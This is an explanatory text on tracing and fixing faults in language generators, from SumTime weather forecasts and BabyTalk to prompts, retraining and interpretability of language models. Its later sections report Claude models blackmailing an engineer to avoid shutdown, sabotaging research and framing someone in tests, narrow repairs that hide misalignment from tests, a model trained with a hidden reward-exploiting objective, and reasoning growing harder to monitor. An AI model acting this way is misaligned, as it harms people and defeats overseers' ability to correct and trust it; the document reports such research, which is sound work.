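A failed test or a user's complaint shows that a text is wrong, but usually not why. In a pipeline, a developer can find the cause by reading each stage's output in order. The fault is in the first stage that produced a wrong result from correct input. The developer changes the rule responsible, runs the generator again on the same input, and then reruns the regression tests, because the old rule may have been right for other inputs.

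SumTime's forecast for 14 July 2003 makes a good example. The weather simulation predicted a wind from the east-southeast all day, at these speeds:

| Hour | 00 | 03 | 06 | 09 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knots | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

SumTime described a wind of 10–15 knots "gradually easing 10 or less by mid afternoon then increasing 11-16 by midnight". A forecaster at Weathernews, the company that used SumTime, changed this to "decreasing 10 or less for a time later". A developer who wanted to know where the two versions parted could check each stage:

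| Stage | SumTime's result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Content selection | 12 knots at 0000, 8 at 1500 and 13 at 2400 | Turns a short lull into two long trends |
| Sentence planning | Ease by mid afternoon, then increase by midnight | Follows from the selected points |
| Surface realization | The finished phrase | Correct in the style of marine forecasts |

The fault is in content selection, so changing SumTime's vocabulary would not have helped. Its linear segmentation fitted two lines to the day's wind, whereas the forecaster saw a steady wind that dropped only at 1500 and 1800.

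Fixing the fault was harder than finding it. Weathernews could edit a file that controlled how closely the lines had to follow the data. A loose enough setting would have merged the two lines into one, but the forecast would then have left out the lull, which the forecaster had kept. Every other forecast would have lost detail too. SumTime needed a way to recognize a temporary dip, and its developers were still looking into better pattern matching when they described the case.

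This method also assumes that some stage has gone wrong. When BT-45 generated text saying that a baby's oxygen had fallen to 8.1 and then to 9.3, every rule had worked as intended. Reiter and colleagues attributed many of BT-45's problems to poor narrative, which is a quality of the whole text, so a developer looking for one broken rule would not have found one.

### What forecasters' corrections revealed

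SumTime's developers also wanted to know which stage caused the most trouble overall. SumTime drafted about 150 forecasts a day, Weathernews forecasters edited the drafts, and the company saved the edited versions. The developers collected 2,728 edited forecasts from June to August 2003, about a million words, and recreated the drafts by rerunning SumTime on the saved weather data.

A program split both versions into phrases, each describing the weather at one point in time, and paired the phrases that corresponded. One forecast came out like this:

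| SumTime's draft | Forecaster's version |
|---|---|
| SW 20-25 | SW 22-27 |
| backing SSW 28-33 by midday | (deleted) |
| then gradually increasing 34-39 by midnight | gradually increasing SSW 34-39 |

Of the 73,041 phrases in the drafts, forecasters left 60% unchanged and edited 30%. The program could not pair the remaining 10%, usually because the forecaster had chosen to report different changes in the weather from those in SumTime's draft. Among the paired phrases, the kind of edit was a clue to which module was at fault.

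| Kind of edit | Number | Share | Where the fault probably lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added or deleted | 35,874 | 65% | Sentence planning: joining phrases and leaving words out |
| Speeds, directions or other data replaced | 10,781 | 20% | Content selection, or the weather data itself |
| Other words replaced | 8,264 | 15% | Sentence planning: choosing words |

The table overstates sentence planning's share of the edits, four in five, because one edit often led to others. In the last phrase of the example above, the forecaster removed "then", added "SSW" and removed "by midnight". The first two edits follow from deleting the middle phrase, which had given the new wind direction. If content selection had left that phrase out, the sentence planner would have produced "gradually increasing SSW 34-39 by midnight" by itself. The table therefore counts two edits as sentence-planning faults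 when they resulted from a decision about content. The developers found that such cases were common but gave no figure, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

The deletion of "by midnight" had a different cause, which was that forecasters disagreed about whether to include such times. An earlier version of SumTime left them out, and the developers put them back after experts objected. Some forecasters then deleted them, so either rule would have led to edits. The developers reasoned that SumTime should keep the words in doubtful cases, because an editor can delete a phrase faster than add one.

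One forecaster changed 4% of SumTime's phrases and another changed 93%. The forecaster with the highest rate was among the most experienced and took pride in well-crafted forecasts. SumTime always used "easing" for a falling wind, which most forecasters accepted, but three usually changed it to "decreasing". SumTime also overused "then", which forecasters often replaced with "and". The developers considered the overuse of "then" a fault and the objection to "easing" a matter of taste, but a program that tallies edits counts both as one replaced word. If the developers had treated every edit as a correction, they would have adapted SumTime to whoever edited the most.

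The researchers who evaluated SumTime had expected forecasters to edit only clear mistakes in its drafts. They concluded that edits were a good measure of how much work SumTime left for its users, but a poor guide to specific faults. Counting five points for each word added or replaced and one for each word deleted, editing took about 15% as much work as writing the forecasts from scratch. They recommended finding the faults by asking forecasters why they had made their changes. They also thought they should have begun by giving all the forecasters the same drafts, which would have shown each person's preferences.

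### Keeping a rule-based generator working

A generator can also become faulty even if no one modifies it, because its data and users change. Weathernews, which used SumTime, wanted bug fixes, support for new sources of weather data, and options for particular clients. Reiter recalls in *Maintaining NLG Systems* that the university researchers found this work too difficult to keep up. They stopped updating SumTime, and Weathernews later stopped using it.

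BT-Family, the BabyTalk program that wrote for parents, had a similar fate. Its developers spent six months repeatedly letting experts try it and making the changes they asked for. A hospital then used it for a few years, and the staff wanted to keep it. But the hospital updated its patient record system, replaced its servers, changed its security policies, and introduced new drugs, sensors and clinical guidelines. Each of these could require changes to rules that had been correct when the developers wrote them.

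Reiter estimates that the research version of BabyTalk, which ran in one hospital, took about six person-years to develop. A commercial version that many hospitals could use and update would have taken around 50, plus ten a year for maintenance, so within five years maintenance would have taken as much work as development. Only five to ten British hospitals had good enough sensors and records to use BabyTalk, potential partners feared lawsuits if it gave dangerous advice, and it never became a product.

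These are rough estimates by someone involved in the project. The two retirements are weak evidence against rule-based generators in general, because the researchers had not designed either system for long-term use. Many changes that a commercial product would handle with a settings file required new code. Reiter says ordinary software maintenance worked reasonably well at Arria, but independent evidence is hard to find. He has never seen an academic paper on maintaining generators, and when his team tried to publish one about SumTime, the reviews were very negative.

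Some maintenance is much easier with a language model. If a client wants forecasts in Spanish, the developer can ask the model for Spanish. Removing an unwanted behaviour is often harder. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, for instance, advice to cheer yourself up by going to the pub with friends encouraged people to break the law. The rules also kept changing and differed from place to place, and Reiter reports that some dialogue systems became unusable because nobody could adapt them. In a rule-based system, a developer could have found the offending sentence and attached a condition to it.

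### Repairing a prompt

Changing the prompt is usually the easiest way to fix a language model's output. Reiter (2026), in *Software engineering of prompts*, describes a familiar programming cycle: find cases where the model fails, add a rule to the prompt, and test again. Sometimes the new rule causes new errors, as happens with ordinary code, but he thinks the problem is worse with prompts because seemingly trivial edits can change the output a great deal.

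In a rule-based generator, a developer can look up which functions use a changed line and concentrate on testing those. But a language model uses the whole prompt when it assigns a probability to each token, so an instruction about tone may also affect which facts the output includes.

In *You can't be model agnostic if you're hand-tuning prompts*, Breunig (2026) examined the system prompts of coding agents, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's request. All of them contained repeated instructions, stern warnings and demands in capital letters. In Claude Code's prompt, the instruction to return multiple tool calls in a single response appears seven times, and a leaked prompt for Claude Fable restates one copyright rule six times. Repeating a condition in a program would gain nothing, but repeating an instruction in a prompt may make the model more likely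 to comply. Each addition also creates more text whose effect the next edit could disrupt.

Such fixes are tailored to one model. Breunig cites a Berkeley-led study which found that companies stay on older models because newer ones break their existing agents. They may not be able to stay for long, because vendors retire old models and developers then have to rework their prompts for the replacement. SumTime's developers dealt with changing data and users, but their programming language gave the same results from one year to the next.

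*Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats prompts as the main programming interface of a new kind of software that needs its own engineering methods. Regression tests carry over fairly easily from conventional software to prompts, but tracing a fault to one line of the prompt is harder. A developer can delete an instruction and see whether the error disappears, but if it does, the cause may still have been a conflict between that instruction and another. Reiter accepts that these problems don't bother many people who build systems with prompts, because they could not have written the software themselves and a flawed system is much better for them than none.

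### Repairing through training

If changing the prompt doesn't work, developers can train the model further. Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally rewarding such behaviour.
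- The behaviour had spread from training on other tasks.
- Safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

They concluded that the third was mostly responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model could use tools. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was continuing a story instead of acting as the assistant it had been trained to be. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem, and later reinforcement learning did not bring it back. Like the older diagnoses, this one traces the fault to a cause, but it places that cause in the training data and not in a particular part of the network.

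The researchers then compared several ways of repairing Claude Sonnet 4. The last column gives the average rate of misaligned actions across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the AI behaves acceptably | 30 million | 15% |
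| Similar situations, in which the AI also explains its values | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, while the model trained on advice did best there overall, although these last two repairs look equally good in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, showed the same weakness. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail in those situations, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

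Kutasov and colleagues call the narrow repair risky because it makes the tests less able to detect misalignment without removing much of it. A programmer could make a similarly narrow repair to DrivingFeedback by adding a rule that prints the right sentence only for the King Street readings. The test would pass, but anyone who read the code would notice the trick. With a trained model, developers need a different kind of test to find out how narrow the repair was.

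Even with the advice data, much depended on the quality of the answers. Claude wrote them and then rewrote them to fit its constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

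Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, and tried to improve its results on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods largely preserved the models' general abilities and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

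The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's narrow repair came from training on one kind of situation, whereas the agents had to do well on several benchmarks, which probably favoured methods that work more broadly. But the agents could do this only because people had already identified the failures and built benchmarks for them. A developer who has just discovered a new kind of failure has no such benchmarks to optimize against, and is in roughly the position Anthropic was in with blackmail.

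### Looking inside the model

"White-box" testing methods use knowledge of a program's internal workings. Reiter claims that they cannot be used on neural generators because these are black boxes. He is still right about code review, his main example, but the general claim is out of date.

To test what inspection can find, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them this objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only give the model prompts, did not. One of the successful teams' tools was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which ideally stands for a single concept. These teams could also search the training data, so inspecting the network doesn't fully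 explain their success. Finding one planted objective may also be easier than finding a fault that arose by accident.

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because a network's neurons, its basic computing units, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks it was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report.

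In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in language models are understandable too. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable. The new figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

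If this is right, developers might be able to read a network's intermediate results after all, though there would still be a great many of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. In one model, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. In a network with 40 such layers, developers would still have 12,800 neurons to read for a single token, whereas DrivingFeedback had five intermediate results for a whole sentence.

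Tracing a faulty output to its cause is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, even though the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

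Other researchers doubt that Cammarata's result makes networks much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things, just as a programmer can know what every variable in a program stands for without knowing how the program uses them.

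### From finding a cause to fixing it

Finding a neuron or feature connected with a fault helps only if changing it removes the fault without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. Subtracting persona vectors achieved this to some extent, but subtracting them too strongly made the models less accurate in general. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model. A feature can therefore be active whenever a behaviour occurs but have little effect on it, in which case changing the feature would do little to fix the fault.

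Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards more practical work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's team has helped investigate incidents including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for diagnosis. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

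Inspection can already help explain why a model did something, but it is not yet a dependable way to repair the model. Kutasov and colleagues corrected the blackmail problem without identifying any neurons. They varied the scenario and the training data, and judged each repair by the model's behavior. For now, inspection probably helps most by suggesting changes to the training data and by giving developers another way to check whether a repair addressed the cause.

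Before training a network, developers can also try to make it easier to repair. Anthropic has studied a form of modular pretraining that confines dual-use knowledge, which people could use for good or harm, to particular modules of a language model. Developers can then switch those modules on or off. This restores some of the convenience of a pipeline, where each kind of decision had a known place. But developers must decide in advance what to separate, so the method suits a known danger, such as knowledge of weapons, better than an unforeseen fault like blackmail.
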